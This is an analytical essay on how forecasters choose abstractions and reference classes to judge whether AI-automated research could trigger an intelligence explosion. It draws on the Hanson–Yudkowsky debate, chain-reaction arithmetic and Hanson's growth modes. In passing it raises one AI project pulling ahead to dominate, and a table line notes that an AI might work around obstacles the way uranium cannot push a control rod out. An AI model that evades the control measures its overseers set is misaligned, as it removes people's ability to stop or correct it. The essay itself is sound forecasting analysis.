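# Where the abstractions used in technology forecasting come from, and how to check them against evidence

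## What an abstraction is and why it decides the forecast

Forecasts about artificial intelligence often depend on whether progress will speed up greatly within a few years if AI systems take over the research that improves them. According to GovAI's *What If Automating AI R&D Triggers an Intelligence Explosion?*, a policy paper of September 2026, the AI company Anthropic reported that AI systems completed 26% of its internal AI research and development in August 2026 with only high-level supervision, up from about 1% earlier in the year. But no company has handed over all of the work, so there is no direct evidence of what happens next. Forecasters have to infer the answer from something else that grew or improved in the past, and there are many candidates.

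People who know the field disagree widely. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) covers three surveys, the earliest from 2016, in which AI researchers judged an argument very close to the opening question. The argument was that once AI systems do nearly all research and development, a feedback loop could make technological progress more than ten times faster in under five years. In every round, the median answer was a 41–60% chance that this argument is broadly correct, but individual answers in the 2016 round were widely spread. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports that only 21% of respondents in that round chose the middle band, while half chose a lower one, including 26% who chose the lowest (0–20%), and 29% chose a higher one.

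Some of this spread must come from differences in technical judgement, but a good deal of it could come from which past events people have in mind. In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2013) sketched three positions. The first compares AI research to search problems in computer science, many of which need exponentially more computing power for each further gain in performance. If the comparison holds, an AI that works on itself soon stalls, and the chance of a great speed-up is near zero. The second compares AI research to the world economy, which has grown at a roughly exponential rate for decades while clever people reinvested their discoveries. In that case, growth should rise gradually as AI does more of the work. The third starts from human evolution, in which the step from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* did not take ten times as long as the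 step from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. Someone who starts there, and adds that an AI could rebuild its own "brain" as no human inventor ever has, will think a take-off close to certain. Yudkowsky warns that each sketch brings in many extra assumptions. Still, it is hard to choose between them because all three appeal to things that really happened. This condition, in which several different concepts fit the same past data but predict different futures, is called underconstraint.

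A concept that does this kind of grouping is an abstraction. It leaves out the other differences between the things it groups, so that people can use what they know about some of them to predict the rest. "Fragile," for example, groups a wine glass with an egg, leaves out that only the egg is food, and lets a person predict what a fall will do to either. Yudkowsky's sketches use "search problem" and "growing economy" in the same way, to make more consequential predictions.

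### Good's argument

The term "intelligence explosion" comes from the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1966, though usually dated to 1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can, and Good concluded that an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) states explicitly that the design process has to repeat, with each AI creating the next, a step that Good left implicit. The recent literature calls this recursive self-improvement, whether the AI rewrites its own files or builds a new system from scratch. Good had described the mechanism as early as 1959, according to Muehlhauser's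 timeline *AI Risk & Opportunity* (2012).

The argument does not justify the word "unquestionably", because a better designer may produce a better design while the improvement shrinks at every step. The missing premise is that an increase in intelligence yields an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes on this point, called this the proportionality thesis.

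A little arithmetic shows why the size of the return matters. Suppose that each unit of improvement in an AI lets it add *k* units to its successor. One initial unit then brings a total of 1 + *k* + *k*² + *k*³ and so on. If *k* is 0.5, the total never goes above 2, and the process fizzles out. If *k* is above 1, every step is larger than the one before. Yudkowsky takes the symbol from nuclear physics, where *k* is the average number of new neutrons that one neutron leads to. The first human-made reactor, which Enrico Fermi started in Chicago in December 1942, had a *k* of 1.0006. Its neutron level doubled every two minutes, slowly enough for Fermi to shut it down after 28 minutes. The slowness came from the 0.6% of neutrons that arrived late; if the prompt neutrons alone had produced a *k* of 1.0006, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the speed of a loop depends on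 its delays as well as on its returns, and Good's argument fixes neither. (Yudkowsky takes care to say that he is not arguing by analogy from uranium to AI.)

An intelligence explosion, as writers now use the term, is rapid growth in AI capability that occurs because AI systems do the research that improves AI systems. Writers differ, however, on how much growth the term requires and what must drive it. GovAI describes years of AI progress compressed into months or less. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) defines a software-driven version, in which the loop keeps accelerating progress even with no growth in computing power or in the number of human researchers. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) gave its participants a definition that ends in growth "beyond our comprehension". A person could consistently expect one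 of these and not another. For example, years of progress might fit into months only because computing power was growing too. Yudkowsky also distinguishes an intelligence explosion from a general economic speed-up, since cheap machine labour could make the whole economy grow much faster without any machine designing a smarter one.

### Inside views, outside views and reference classes

The vocabulary for choosing precedents comes from psychology, in particular from a story about a school curriculum. Kahneman and Lovallo (1993), in *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, argued that people tend to treat each problem as unique and neglect the statistics of the past. The web post *Kahneman's Planning Anecdote* reprints the story from their paper. In 1976 Daniel Kahneman was working with a team in Israel on a high-school curriculum about judgement and decision making. He asked each member to write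 down how long a complete draft would take, and the answers ran from 18 to 30 months. Then he asked the team's expert on curriculum development how other teams had fared from a comparable stage. The expert said that about 40% had given up, and that he could think of none among the rest that had finished in less than seven years or more than ten. He also thought this team was slightly below average. The team carried on anyway and finished about eight years later.

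The members' own estimates came from an inside view, a forecast made from the details and causes of the case at hand. The expert's answer was an outside view, a forecast made from the outcomes of similar past cases, setting aside the details of this one. Those past cases are called a reference class. Kahneman gives a simpler example in McKinsey Quarterly. Someone who knows only what city a woman lives in should guess that her height is the average for women there. If they then learn that her son plays centre for his school basketball team, they should adjust upward from that average.

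Kahneman writes that the accuracy of the expert's forecast in the curriculum story was surely a fluke and should not count as evidence for the outside view. Many people who retell the story are less careful. His case for the method is general, and it depends on the forecaster choosing the reference class properly. This is fairly easy for curricula or bridges, and planners have made the method routine. *From Nobel Prize to project management* quotes the American Planning Association urging planners to use reference classes alongside their traditional methods. But choosing the reference class is most of the problem in forecasting AI research that AI systems carry out.

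Yudkowsky had raised this worry in June 2008 in a dialogue, *The Outside View's Domain*. Someone who has seen many humans sleep for eight hours can conclude that the next human will probably do the same, but should be less sure about a cat. Transfer of a pattern from one domain to another gets less reliable as the difference between them grows. A character in the dialogue objects that any software manager could then escape unwelcome statistics by claiming that his project is as unlike other projects as a cat is unlike a human. The reply is that such managers are fools, which is true but doesn't provide a rule for deciding when a case is too different for the statistics to apply.

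### The debate of 2008

A few months later the worry led to a long public argument between Yudkowsky, who worked on AI theory at what became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University. In November and December 2008 they argued on *Overcoming Bias*, the blog they shared, about whether an AI could improve its own capabilities very quickly, which both called "foom". *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013) collects their posts, guest posts by Carl Shulman and James Miller, and the transcript of Hanson and Yudkowsky's in-person debate in 2011.

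In a post summarizing their debate, Hanson wrote that he and Yudkowsky agreed that machine intelligence would have an almost unprecedented impact, that it would more likely than not arrive within a century, and that long-term historical trends give some information about the future, but not much. They disagreed most about the chance that a single hand-coded AI would go suddenly and without warning from nearly powerless to overwhelmingly powerful. Hanson put it below 1% and took Yudkowsky to put it above 10%.

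This disagreement is more about locality than speed. Hanson also expected fast growth, and projected from earlier growth modes (his term for long periods in which the human economy grew at a roughly steady exponential rate) that a coming economy would double every week to every month. But he expected many firms and people to trade and copy innovations, so that the whole economy would accelerate and no single project would leave the others far behind. Yudkowsky thought one system could pull far ahead. He explained why in a hurried comment, using the analogy of a labourer pushing a wheelbarrow. If the wheelbarrow moves at constant speed, a graph of its distance over time is a straight line. If its speed depends on how far it has already gone, the line becomes an exponential curve. On his account, people have improved science and tools for centuries without redesigning their own brains. An AI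 that used its ideas to improve itself could then produce better ideas, and he thought the result would be either flat, below some threshold, or explosive, above it.

A disagreement about one historical case moved them from arguing about AI to arguing about method. Hanson had opened with an imaginary company, UberTool, which plans to improve a set of tools that help to improve one another, keep the improvements to itself, and then suddenly expand to dominate most industries. The nearest real example he could find was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build such a set of tools. In 1968 Engelbart's team showed the computer mouse in public for the first time, along with hypertext, email and video conferencing. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and dispersed, having displaced almost nobody. Hanson's explanation was that most tools need thousands of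 small insights, which usually build up across a large community of makers and users. He asked why, if the UberTool plan is unreasonable, the same plan would be reasonable for a small team of AI minds.

Yudkowsky called the comparison "flabbergasting". He set Engelbart aside because he put most weight on how quickly a competitor's output becomes an input to its own further improvement, and a computer mouse does very little to improve its user's brain. Hanson had offered Engelbart as a failed case of self-improvement, but Yudkowsky did not accept that it was the kind of self-improvement in question, so more facts about Engelbart could not have settled the disagreement.

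### The weak inside view

Hanson once suggested checking whether Yudkowsky's theory fitted past growth rates. Yudkowsky admitted that the idea had never occurred to him, and in *The Weak Inside View*, a post of 18 November 2008, he tried to say what kind of forecast his theory could support. He thought that when the parts of a problem are precisely predictable, as with the path of a moon rocket, a forecaster can use a strong inside view to calculate an outcome nobody has seen before. The outside view does better when a problem is one of many with similar causes and people are habitually too optimistic about them. When something is new and the underlying causes have changed, he thought that both fail, the outside view because people only end up arguing over which past cases count as similar. That leaves the weak inside view, in which the forecaster pictures the causes at work and draws only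 loose, qualitative conclusions, and only when the support strongly favors one side.

His example was Moore's law, the long-running trend of computer chips packing in more components. He accepted extending the curve from 2008 to 2015, but objected to extending it past the arrival of superintelligent machines, because the curve was produced by human engineers, who think at a certain speed. He was very confident that progress would speed up if minds that run a million times faster replaced them, but he would not claim that the doubling time should halve, or even that growth would remain exponential.

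This modesty is reasonable, but a method that yields only a direction cannot tell us whether progress speeds up *greatly* and *within a few years*, which was the opening question. The exceptions are cases as extreme as the million-fold one, and AI systems that still need scarce computing power to test their ideas may be nowhere near that. Yudkowsky also conceded that he could not think of a historical episode in which this method and trend extrapolation had clashed, so the method had no track record. Hanson was unsure that his own trend would hold. Asked how surprised he would be if the series of growth modes did not continue, he answered "one or two bits of surprise", which corresponds to a probability of a half to a quarter.

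### Who draws the boundary

By this point Yudkowsky was describing the choice as one between surface analogies and causal understanding. Hanson rejected that framing the next day in *Abstraction, Not Analogy*, using a hammer as an example. Its volume and mass matter for carrying it in a tool kit, its texture and colour for displaying it as wall art, and its length and conductivity for seeing why nobody should hold it up in a lightning storm. A mask of similar texture and colour is like the hammer to a decorator, but that similarity doesn't help someone who has to carry them. On this view, a feature is more or less useful for some purpose, not deep or shallow in itself, and analogy and causal modelling are two of many ways of reasoning with abstractions. For machine minds, Hanson preferred the abstractions that economists use to study innovation and growth. In those terms, he considered the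 arrival of humans, farming and industry relevantly similar to what was coming.

Yudkowsky's answer, *Whence Your Abstractions?*, came out on 20 November. An abstraction, he wrote, is a boundary drawn around possible things, and such boundaries are "in no sense neutral", since each amounts to an instruction to lump certain things together for prediction. Using one word for human brains, farming, industry and self-improving AI therefore very nearly settles the argument. He wanted to know where the boundary came from. One can predict that hemlock will kill Socrates because it has killed other people, or, without having seen anyone drink it, from his biochemistry and the way coniine, the poison in hemlock, disrupts the junction between nerve and muscle. Yudkowsky added that even the tool kit grouping has causes behind it. A thin pin ten feet long has little volume and mass but is hard to pack,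 so shape matters too, as people see when they picture the packing.

Both men seem to be right about their main point. Causal reasoning does depend on existing categories (the prediction about coniine draws on what chemists know of organic molecules in general), so Yudkowsky's method also relied on abstractions. And the decision to group farming with AI does depend on some belief about what drives them both. Hanson largely supplied that belief in his reply. He said Yudkowsky was describing a sudden growth speed-up due to an expanded feedback channel, in a system whose capacity depends mainly on its knowledge, and that thousands of researchers had spent decades trying out the concepts of growth economics on such systems. Yudkowsky's central concept was "optimization", roughly the power to hit small targets in a large space of possibilities. One reader pointed out under the post that this is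 just as broad as Hanson's.

When Hanson appeals to thousands of researchers, he is appealing to vetting, which means testing an abstraction against examples, data and rival abstractions before relying on it. This is a lower standard than proof. In a later post, *Vet Abstractions*, he said his main criticism of discussions of AI risk was that they lacked such vetting. He suggested ways to do it, such as checking whether an abstract claim holds in examples, or applying two related abstractions to the same case and comparing what follows. A commenter objected that respected communities have been wrong for very long stretches, as physicians were before the twentieth century, and were corrected only by testing their ideas against something checkable. This is a good objection to both sides of the 2008 debate. Long use in economics shows that a concept works on economies, but AI research may or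 may not behave like an economy.

To answer the opening question, a forecaster needs to make several checks, in roughly this order. The first is to trace each concept to the field it came from. The next is to list the historical cases and what each predicts, and to decide which of them belong in a class with AI. The forecaster then tests the concept on data that wasn't used to build it, checks whether the causes behind the pattern also operate in AI research, and scores the forecasts that people have already made with the concept. The forecaster combines the remaining cases into a probability only after these checks.

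## Trace each concept to the field it came from

Most of the concepts that people use to forecast AI were developed for other purposes. Economists developed some to explain why the world grew rich, and physicists developed others to control reactors. Each concept includes simplifications that suited its original purpose. The first check is therefore to find out who developed the concept, from what data, for what purpose, and what they held fixed. What they held fixed usually matters most, because nobody can learn the effect of something from data in which it never varied. For an intelligence explosion, the main assumption to check is that humans do the research, at human speed. AI systems would take over that work, but nearly all the data behind the usual concepts come from times when humans did all the research.

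### Boundaries drawn by likeness and by cause

Yudkowsky asked for this check in *Whence Your Abstractions?*, arguing that people draw every conceptual boundary using older ones. For example, people can't identify humans as the things that wear clothes, speak and have a certain shape unless they can already identify clothing and speech. He guessed that a real AI might spend 80% of its computing effort on drawing boundaries good enough to reason with.

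His hemlock example shows two ways to draw these boundaries, by likeness and by cause. Someone who expects Socrates to die because other drinkers did is making an analogical argument, which the encyclopedia entry *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* defines as one that cites accepted similarities between two systems to support the conclusion that they share a further one. Someone who reasons from what the poison does to the junction between nerve and muscle is drawing the boundary by cause. The difference matters only in unfamiliar cases. A horse looks very little like the people who died, so someone going by likeness has no good way to decide whether it is similar enough. Someone who knows how the poison works can ask whether a horse has the same kind of junction.

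A boundary drawn by cause can extend to things nobody has seen before, provided that they consist of familiar parts. Yudkowsky made this claim about the origin of life in a comment that Hanson and Yudkowsky reprint. He argued that no earlier event resembled the first molecule that copied itself, but its atoms behaved like all other atoms, so a mind that modelled them could have predicted what followed. In a post from the day before, he wondered whether he himself would have foreseen birds and humans, or would have expected the new molecule to reach the walls of its tidal pool and stop.

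A reader called Aron complained that the hemlock comparison was unfair because one side talks like a five-year-old and the other like a graduate. He thought the real question was how much the forecaster knows about the underlying mechanics. He seems to me to describe the difficulty correctly, though his point also supports Yudkowsky's distinction.

 Chemists know a great deal about the poison, and nobody has comparable knowledge of what makes AI research succeed.

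Yudkowsky asked the same question about Hanson's hammer. People know not to hold a hammer up in a lightning storm because they already have a category of conductive things that are dangerous to hold up high, and they only have to check whether a hammer belongs in it. They learned the category from experience and later explained it by theory.

His more damaging objection was that Hanson never reaches a new conclusion about the hammer by grouping it with other things. Hanson's examples all start from properties that anyone can measure on the hammer itself, whereas in 2008 there was no self-improving AI to measure. Hanson replied that everything is new to people at some point, and that they always make sense of it with abstractions collected from older things. That is true, but it doesn't settle which older things to use.

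Some experimental evidence supports Yudkowsky's view that groupings tend to hide a causal theory. *Constructing causal stories*, a psychology paper, reports three experiments on whether people predict by matching features or by building a model of what causes what. Participants' predictions and generalisations to new situations fitted the causal account better, and so did their mistakes, including false memories of what had happened. A forecaster who finds the causal theory behind a grouping therefore still has to check whether it is correct.

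### Innovation in growth economics

Hanson took his main concepts from economists who study growth, although he had trained in physics and philosophy and spent nine years as a computer researcher. He relied most on growth economics for this question because it makes sense of innovation and groups seemingly dissimilar events into useful categories. In a post in the Hanson and Yudkowsky collection, he described his style as applying standard methods to unusual topics.

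*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* describes two models from this field that later writers applied to AI. Michael Kremer (1993) wanted to explain growth over the last million years, during which the growth rate was roughly proportional to the size of the population. His equations produce hyperbolic growth, which accelerates until the modeled quantity becomes infinite at a finite date. Such explosions are harder to get in Charles Jones's (1995) model, because researchers working at the same time partly duplicate one another's efforts and new ideas get harder to find as they are used up. With a constant number of researchers, technology could not sustain even exponential growth. Jones suggested that it had grown exponentially because the population, and with it the supply of researchers, was also growing exponentially.

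The researchers in these models are people, who can grow in number but don't think faster or better as technology improves. Recent work on AI replaces the number of researchers with computing power multiplied by the efficiency of the AI that runs on it. Research then raises efficiency, which has the same effect as adding researchers and so leads to more research. With this change, Jones's model, which otherwise produces fairly steady growth, can produce explosive growth.

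Economists have tested a slow version of this loop, in which better technology supported more people and some of those people had ideas. The new people took generations to arrive, whereas an AI company could install more efficient software in an afternoon. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* points out that the substitution produces an explosion of efficiency, or of labour, while intelligence in the model stays constant. The result may therefore be a lower bound, since an AI could also put its research effort into becoming more intelligent.

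Yudkowsky was harsher about what economics leaves out. His post *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* (24 November 2008) described the field as largely the study of repeatable production. In his example, an economist can observe someone repeatedly turning a potato and an hour of labour into a potato clock and selling it for two potatoes. Discoveries are all different, so they are hard to measure in a common unit, and he thought economists treated them as the output of "black-box engineers and scientists". He asked readers to correct him if he was being unfair. They told him about endogenous growth theory, which includes innovation in the model, and he added a note to the post.

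So Yudkowsky's charge was too strong, as Jones had put researchers into his equations thirteen years earlier. But it was partly right, because the equations relate the number of researchers to the flow of ideas without describing how researchers think. Yudkowsky didn't blame economists for leaving that to cognitive scientists. This division of labour is sensible as long as the way researchers think stays much the same.

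### Optimisation power

Yudkowsky's preferred concept, optimisation, came from thinking about evolution and AI design. In a June 2008 post, he asked readers to imagine randomly jumbling the parts of a car. The result would almost certainly not be a vehicle, let alone one as good as the original. Optimisation means producing things that would be this improbable by chance. Its power can be measured in bits, where each extra bit halves the share of random arrangements that would be at least as good. Forty bits correspond to about one arrangement in a trillion, since 2⁴⁰ is roughly 1.1 trillion.

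The concept groups natural selection with human thought because both find designs that make up a tiny fraction of the possible ones. Yudkowsky called this an approximation, since neither evolution nor people pursue perfectly consistent goals. In 2013 he used the concept to define intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization". Bees build hives and beavers build dams, but a human engineer can work across these domains by looking at both and designing a dam with a honeycomb structure.

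He then explained that he had invented the definition for his work on machine intelligence itself, and warned that it might not be suitable for reasoning about an intelligence explosion. The size of the target that a search process hits doesn't correspond very directly to most of what people can observe in history. For example, economists can estimate output and population, but nobody can look up how many bits of optimisation went into the steam engine.

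The optimiser stays mostly fixed in this concept's source material. Natural selection changes genes, but genes seldom change how natural selection works. Yudkowsky's exceptions include sexual recombination, cells and DNA. Human brains likewise stayed essentially the same while people improved their tools. This is a good reason to expect growth to look different if an AI could improve the optimiser itself, but it also means there are very few cases from which to estimate how different.

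Hanson objected that Yudkowsky relied on abstractions he had worked out himself, which few other analysts had adopted and nobody had proven on a range of events. Yudkowsky answered that the idea of an intelligence explosion was Good's, and that numerous AI researchers believed something similar. Hanson didn't dispute this, but said earlier descriptions were "pretty hand-wavy" compared with the detail usual in growth economics. He added that economists pay close attention to which changes raise growth rates, and he wanted to see how Yudkowsky's distinction between improving a product and improving the optimiser compared with the distinctions they draw. Hanson had the stronger argument, because many people can share an idea that none of them has tested.

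### Exponential trends in computing hardware

Gordon Moore's original law described how many transistors manufacturers could fit into a given area of chip. People have since drawn similar curves for speed, price and storage, with doubling times of about twelve months to three years, according to Yudkowsky. The curve for the speed of a single processor broke down in 2004, but the one for transistor density still held when Yudkowsky wrote in 2013.

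The horizontal axis of such a curve shows calendar time, but engineers produced the improvements. Chip makers put in exponentially more research hours and more money to keep the curve going. Yudkowsky suggests that Intel may have adjusted its research spending to match the pace the industry expected, in which case some of the smoothness would have come from planning. He did not know how to check this with existing data.

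Yudkowsky once put the problem to the futurist Ray Kurzweil, who had a chart showing Moore's law continuing unchanged from computers as powerful as a human brain (itself a disputed yardstick) to computers a billion times as powerful. Kurzweil replied that machine superintelligence would allow the trend to continue. He treated the trend as fundamental and expected machine intelligence to fit it, whereas Yudkowsky thought the trend depended on the engineers, an objection he also made in *The Weak Inside View*. Yudkowsky adds that Kurzweil was answering on the spot in 2001 and seems to have changed his position since.

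Suppose computing speed doubles every 18 months with human researchers, and that the researchers then move onto the computers. After the first doubling they work twice as fast, so the next takes 9 months, and the one after that 4.5 months. The total, 18 + 9 + 4.5 + …, is 36 months, when the calculated speed becomes infinite. Yudkowsky doesn't believe this figure, and real chip-making would have to wait for factories and experiments. But the calculation uses the same 18-month doubling time as the ordinary forecast of steady exponential growth. It differs only in assuming that the researchers speed up with the computers, and the data behind the original trend don't cover that case.

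### The chain reaction

Unlike the other concepts, the chain reaction does not involve researchers. It depends on *k*, which physicists call the multiplication factor. Uranium atoms sometimes split spontaneously, so a pile of uranium always contains a few stray neutrons that can start chains. When *k* is below 1, each chain has an average of 1/(1 − *k*) neutrons in total, including the first. The total is 10 when *k* is 0.9, 100 when *k* is 0.99, and about 1,667 when *k* is 0.9994. At 1.0006 the sum has no limit. The step from 0.9994 to 1.0006 is tiny compared with the step from 0.9 to 0.99, but it turns a reaction that levels off into one that grows until something stops it.

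*Cascades, Cycles, Insight* describes how Fermi's team saw this in Chicago. Fermi had calculated that the pile would reach a *k* of 1 between its 56th and 57th layers. With the 57th in place, he had a neutron-absorbing rod pulled out in stages. At the first stage he pointed to the spot on the graph where the line would level off, and it did. The same thing happened at the next few stages, each time at a higher level. At 3:25 p.m. he ordered the rod out another twelve inches and announced that this time the line would keep climbing. By the time he shut the pile down, the reaction had grown about 16,000-fold, according to *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1*, part of the online companion to a book on the dangers of AI.

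Someone who had watched the graph all day without knowing about neutrons would have expected it to level off again. Yudkowsky argued that a regular, repeating process can still produce a sudden change, and that people who extrapolate from past behaviour will miss it. But one reader compared Fermi to Hanson, who also saw himself as having a well-established theory and a definite forecast, and compared Yudkowsky to someone telling Fermi not to be so sure of his calculations. Another reader replied that Fermi had a precise mechanism whose predictions he could confirm by experiment, while Hanson had only a rough line through several historical events, but admitted that Yudkowsky had not produced a mathematical model either. This seems the fairest verdict, because neither man knew anything about AI research comparable to what Fermi knew about neutrons.

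### How much a good origin is worth

Hanson's main defence of his concepts was that they were "not just some arbitrary list of prior events" but had been vetted for decades. This defence deserves weight because when many people apply a concept to many cases, they tend to find its mistakes. Jones's work, for example, shows growth economists revising their own models. The economists' concepts also have high standing in their field. Naudé (2026), in *To Infinity and Beyond! Anthropocentric Stories of Innovation and Growth*, explains the theory to non-specialists in light of the 2025 Nobel prize in economics. Optimisation power has had no comparable vetting or standing.

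Yudkowsky had already answered in the post Hanson was responding to, where he argued that putting farming and AI in one class rests on a causal theory, whether or not anyone states it. Hanson had written that he conceived of the earlier transitions "in terms of sudden growth speedups", and Yudkowsky asked whether that was really the root of the abstraction. If it were, the class would be of little use for predicting whether AI will bring a speedup, because everything in the class did so by definition. Hanson's description of a system that runs mainly on knowledge and gains a wider feedback channel is a better basis for the class, but it is also a causal claim about AI, and the thousands of researchers had been testing their concepts on things other than AI.

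A good origin is evidence that a concept has survived testing, but not that the tests covered the new case. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* recounts an example from nuclear physics. The designers of the Castle Bravo bomb knew that one form of lithium in its fuel, lithium-6, would contribute to the explosion, but they knew of no such contribution from the other, lithium-7. Lithium-7 did contribute, and the bomb was three times as powerful as they expected. Few concepts have a better origin than those of nuclear physics, but the error came from a part of the problem that earlier work hadn't covered.

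Yudkowsky brings the economists' version of this warning, the Lucas critique, into the debate. Lucas argued in 1976 that a statistical pattern found under one policy may fail under another, because the new policy changes the behaviour that produced it. Replacing the researchers would be a much bigger change than most policies. A concept with a poor origin can still be correct. Yudkowsky may be right about optimisation even though hardly anyone has tested the idea, but a forecaster should put less confidence in it until someone does.

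### A provenance record for the chain reaction

Writing the answers down makes gaps easier to see. The record below is for the chain reaction. Of the concepts above, it has the best-documented origin.

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| What is the concept? | A process in which each event causes, on average, *k* further events of the same kind. |
| Who made it, and in what field? | Nuclear physicists, among them Fermi and Leo Szilard. |
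| From what data? | The known behaviour of neutrons and uranium atoms, which Fermi checked against readings from the pile at each stage. |
| For what purpose? | To predict when a pile would sustain a reaction, and to keep the reaction slow enough to stop. |
| What did they hold fixed? | The kind of event. One fission is much like the next, so *k* stays steady unless conditions in the pile change. |
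| Where are the researchers? | Outside the process. Fermi changed *k* by moving a rod, and the neutrons had no part in the decision. |
| Who carried it over to AI? | Yudkowsky used it in *Cascades, Cycles, Insight* in 2008, where he called the analogy inexact. In 2013 Yudkowsky used *k* to stand for the return on investing intelligence in more intelligence. |
| What is different in AI research? | Nobody can apply the same improvement to the same line of code twice, so every step needs a new idea and *k* may change each time. An AI might also work around an obstacle, whereas uranium bricks do not push a control rod back out. |
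| In what range has it been tested? | Fermi's run reached a *k* of 1.0006 at low power. In a nuclear explosion, *k* can be around 2.3. All of this concerns neutrons. |
| Does AI research lie within that range? | Nuclear physics gives no evidence that it does. *The Tale of Chicago Pile-1* concedes that people are very far from modelling AI as well as Fermi understood chain reactions. |
| What can a forecaster use it for? | To ask whether one improvement in AI leads to more or less than one further improvement of equal size, and how long each round takes. The value of *k* has to come from data on AI research. |

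## List the historical cases and what each one predicts

Forecasters get their numbers from historical cases, not from the origins of their concepts. Five kinds of case recur in arguments about an intelligence explosion: the rare speed-ups in the growth of the world economy, the evolution of the human brain, inventions whose makers hoped to use them to invent more, sudden jumps in particular technologies, and the slow spread of general-purpose technologies such as electricity. These cases mostly measure different things. For example, a forecaster who becomes convinced that the world economy will one day double every fortnight has learned little about whether one AI project will leave the others behind, or how intelligent its machines will be.

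### Speed-ups in the world economy

In the working paper *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998, revised 2000), Hanson tried to describe two million years of economic history with three steady growth rates. Nobody kept accounts for most of that period, so he relied on the economic historian Brad De Long, who had estimated output from population by assuming that more output mostly meant more people while everyone lived close to subsistence. De Long's figures for dates before 10,000 BC rested on forty-year-old speculation from a single source, so Hanson used newer population estimates instead, some from genetics. This gave him 54 data points. According to the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving, he was the first to look at output rather than population over such a long period.

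Hanson's three modes are hunting, farming and industry. He used a standard economic formula to let each overlap with the next. If *x* is the old sector's output and *y* is the new one's, total output is (*x*^*a* + *y*^*a*)^(1/*a*). When *a* is 1, the formula adds the two outputs. A large *a* makes the economy switch abruptly to whichever sector is bigger, and an *a* close to zero makes the change very gradual. In the best fit, *a* was 2.4 for the arrival of farming, which competed with hunting for land and workers. It was 0.094 for the arrival of industry, which better farming helped by freeing workers. Hanson also put the growth of animal brains before these three as a reference mode, though it is growth in size, not output.

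| Mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brains | 34 million years | – |
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 152-fold |
| Farming | 909 years | 246-fold |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 144-fold |

The forecast is the industrial doubling time, 6.3 years or about 2,300 days, divided by an earlier speed-up. If the next mode is 246 times faster, as farming was, the economy will double every 9 days. The other two speed-ups give 15 and 16 days. Hanson reported these results in weeks (1.3, 2.1 and 2.3) and called the estimate "remarkably precise". It also looks robust, since the geometric average of the three speed-ups is about 175, which gives 13 days, and dropping any one of them only moves the answer to between 12 and 16 days.

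But the three speed-ups could be similar by chance, and only two of them compare one economy with another. Hanson assumed that each speed-up is an independent draw from the same distribution. If so, the next one has a one-in-four chance of being the largest of the four and a one-in-four chance of being the smallest, so it has a one-in-two chance of falling outside the range used to make the forecast. If the forecaster leaves out animal brains, because they aren't an economy, only two speed-ups remain and that chance rises to two-thirds.

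The precision also depends on the formula. Hanson fitted a second model that adds up four exponentials, and its average error was almost the same (1.8%, against 1.7%). This model splits industry into a mode that doubles every 58 years and a later one that doubles every 15, so the last two speed-ups are about 15-fold and 4-fold. The predicted next doubling time then ranges from about three weeks to four years, and the average speed-up gives between four and five months. Leaving out the farming transition raises this to nine months, and leaving out the 4-fold speed-up lowers it to about two months. Hanson preferred the three-mode model, and thought the sum needed the 58-year mode only to describe a slow transition.

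The choice of starting point also causes problems. The world economy doubled roughly every 15 years over the twentieth century, but the three-mode model treats this as a stage on the way to a true industrial doubling time of about six years. Treder (2005), in *Next Big Thing*, reports that industry is about 60 times faster than farming on the first figure and 150 times faster on the second. In a 2008 IEEE Spectrum article, *Economics Of The Singularity*, Hanson combined speed-ups of 60 to 250 with the 15-year figure and concluded that the economy would soon double every week to every month. But dividing 15 years by those speed-ups gives three weeks to three months. Starting from 6.3 years gives roughly his range (9 to 38 days), but the 60-fold speed-up was derived from the 15-year figure, so it can't be used with the shorter one.

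Hanson's published forecasts have changed accordingly. *Long-Run Growth Trends* (Hanson, 1998), a short online announcement, forecast a new growth mode starting within the next 50 years or so, with a doubling time between one month and four years. In December 2000, Hanson wrote only that the pattern "weakly suggests" a new mode within a century, and he expected its doubling time to be days. By 2023, he expected doublings every few months or faster, at some point in the next few centuries.

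The predicted date is the weakest part of the forecast. If the industrial mode lasts for as many doublings as hunting or farming did, it should have ended in 1976 or 1996. If it lasts for 16 doublings, as the growth of brains did, the next transition would come in 2072. A reader of Hanson's post *Testing My Growth Model* complained that "within a century or so" is hardly a prediction, because if growth took off in 2130, Hanson would be right but most people who remembered his forecast would be dead.

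Hanson used the same history to forecast who would gain. In *Outside View of Singularity* (June 2008), he argued that early movers gained from each transition, but by less each time. Britain started the Industrial Revolution, yet it did not gain much relative to the rest of Western Europe. He suggested three reasons for the decline: fewer generations now fit into one doubling time, people share knowledge better, so those with a new insight displace others less, and regions depend on each other more. He therefore expected moderate inequality, "nothing like a basement AI taking over the world". A reader replied that rivals can easily copy farming and industrial methods, whereas an AI company can keep its code on its own server. If that is right, the trend towards freer copying could stop with AI, and Hanson's forecast depends on that trend continuing.

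Hanson's best argument for expecting another speed-up is that each growth mode may have needed the one before it. In a passage that Econlib quotes, he suggests that humans could not grow through culture until animal brains were large enough, that farming had to wait until hunters lived densely enough, and that industry had to wait until there were enough farmers. AI fits this pattern because it could relieve the shortage of human time and attention, which nearly everything in the economy uses. About two-thirds of income in rich countries goes directly to wages. Hanson noted that his forecast requires machines that can do most mental work as well as people, but does not depend on how fast their intelligence rises. It therefore concerns the general economic speed-up that Yudkowsky distinguished from an intelligence explosion, and it could come true without one.

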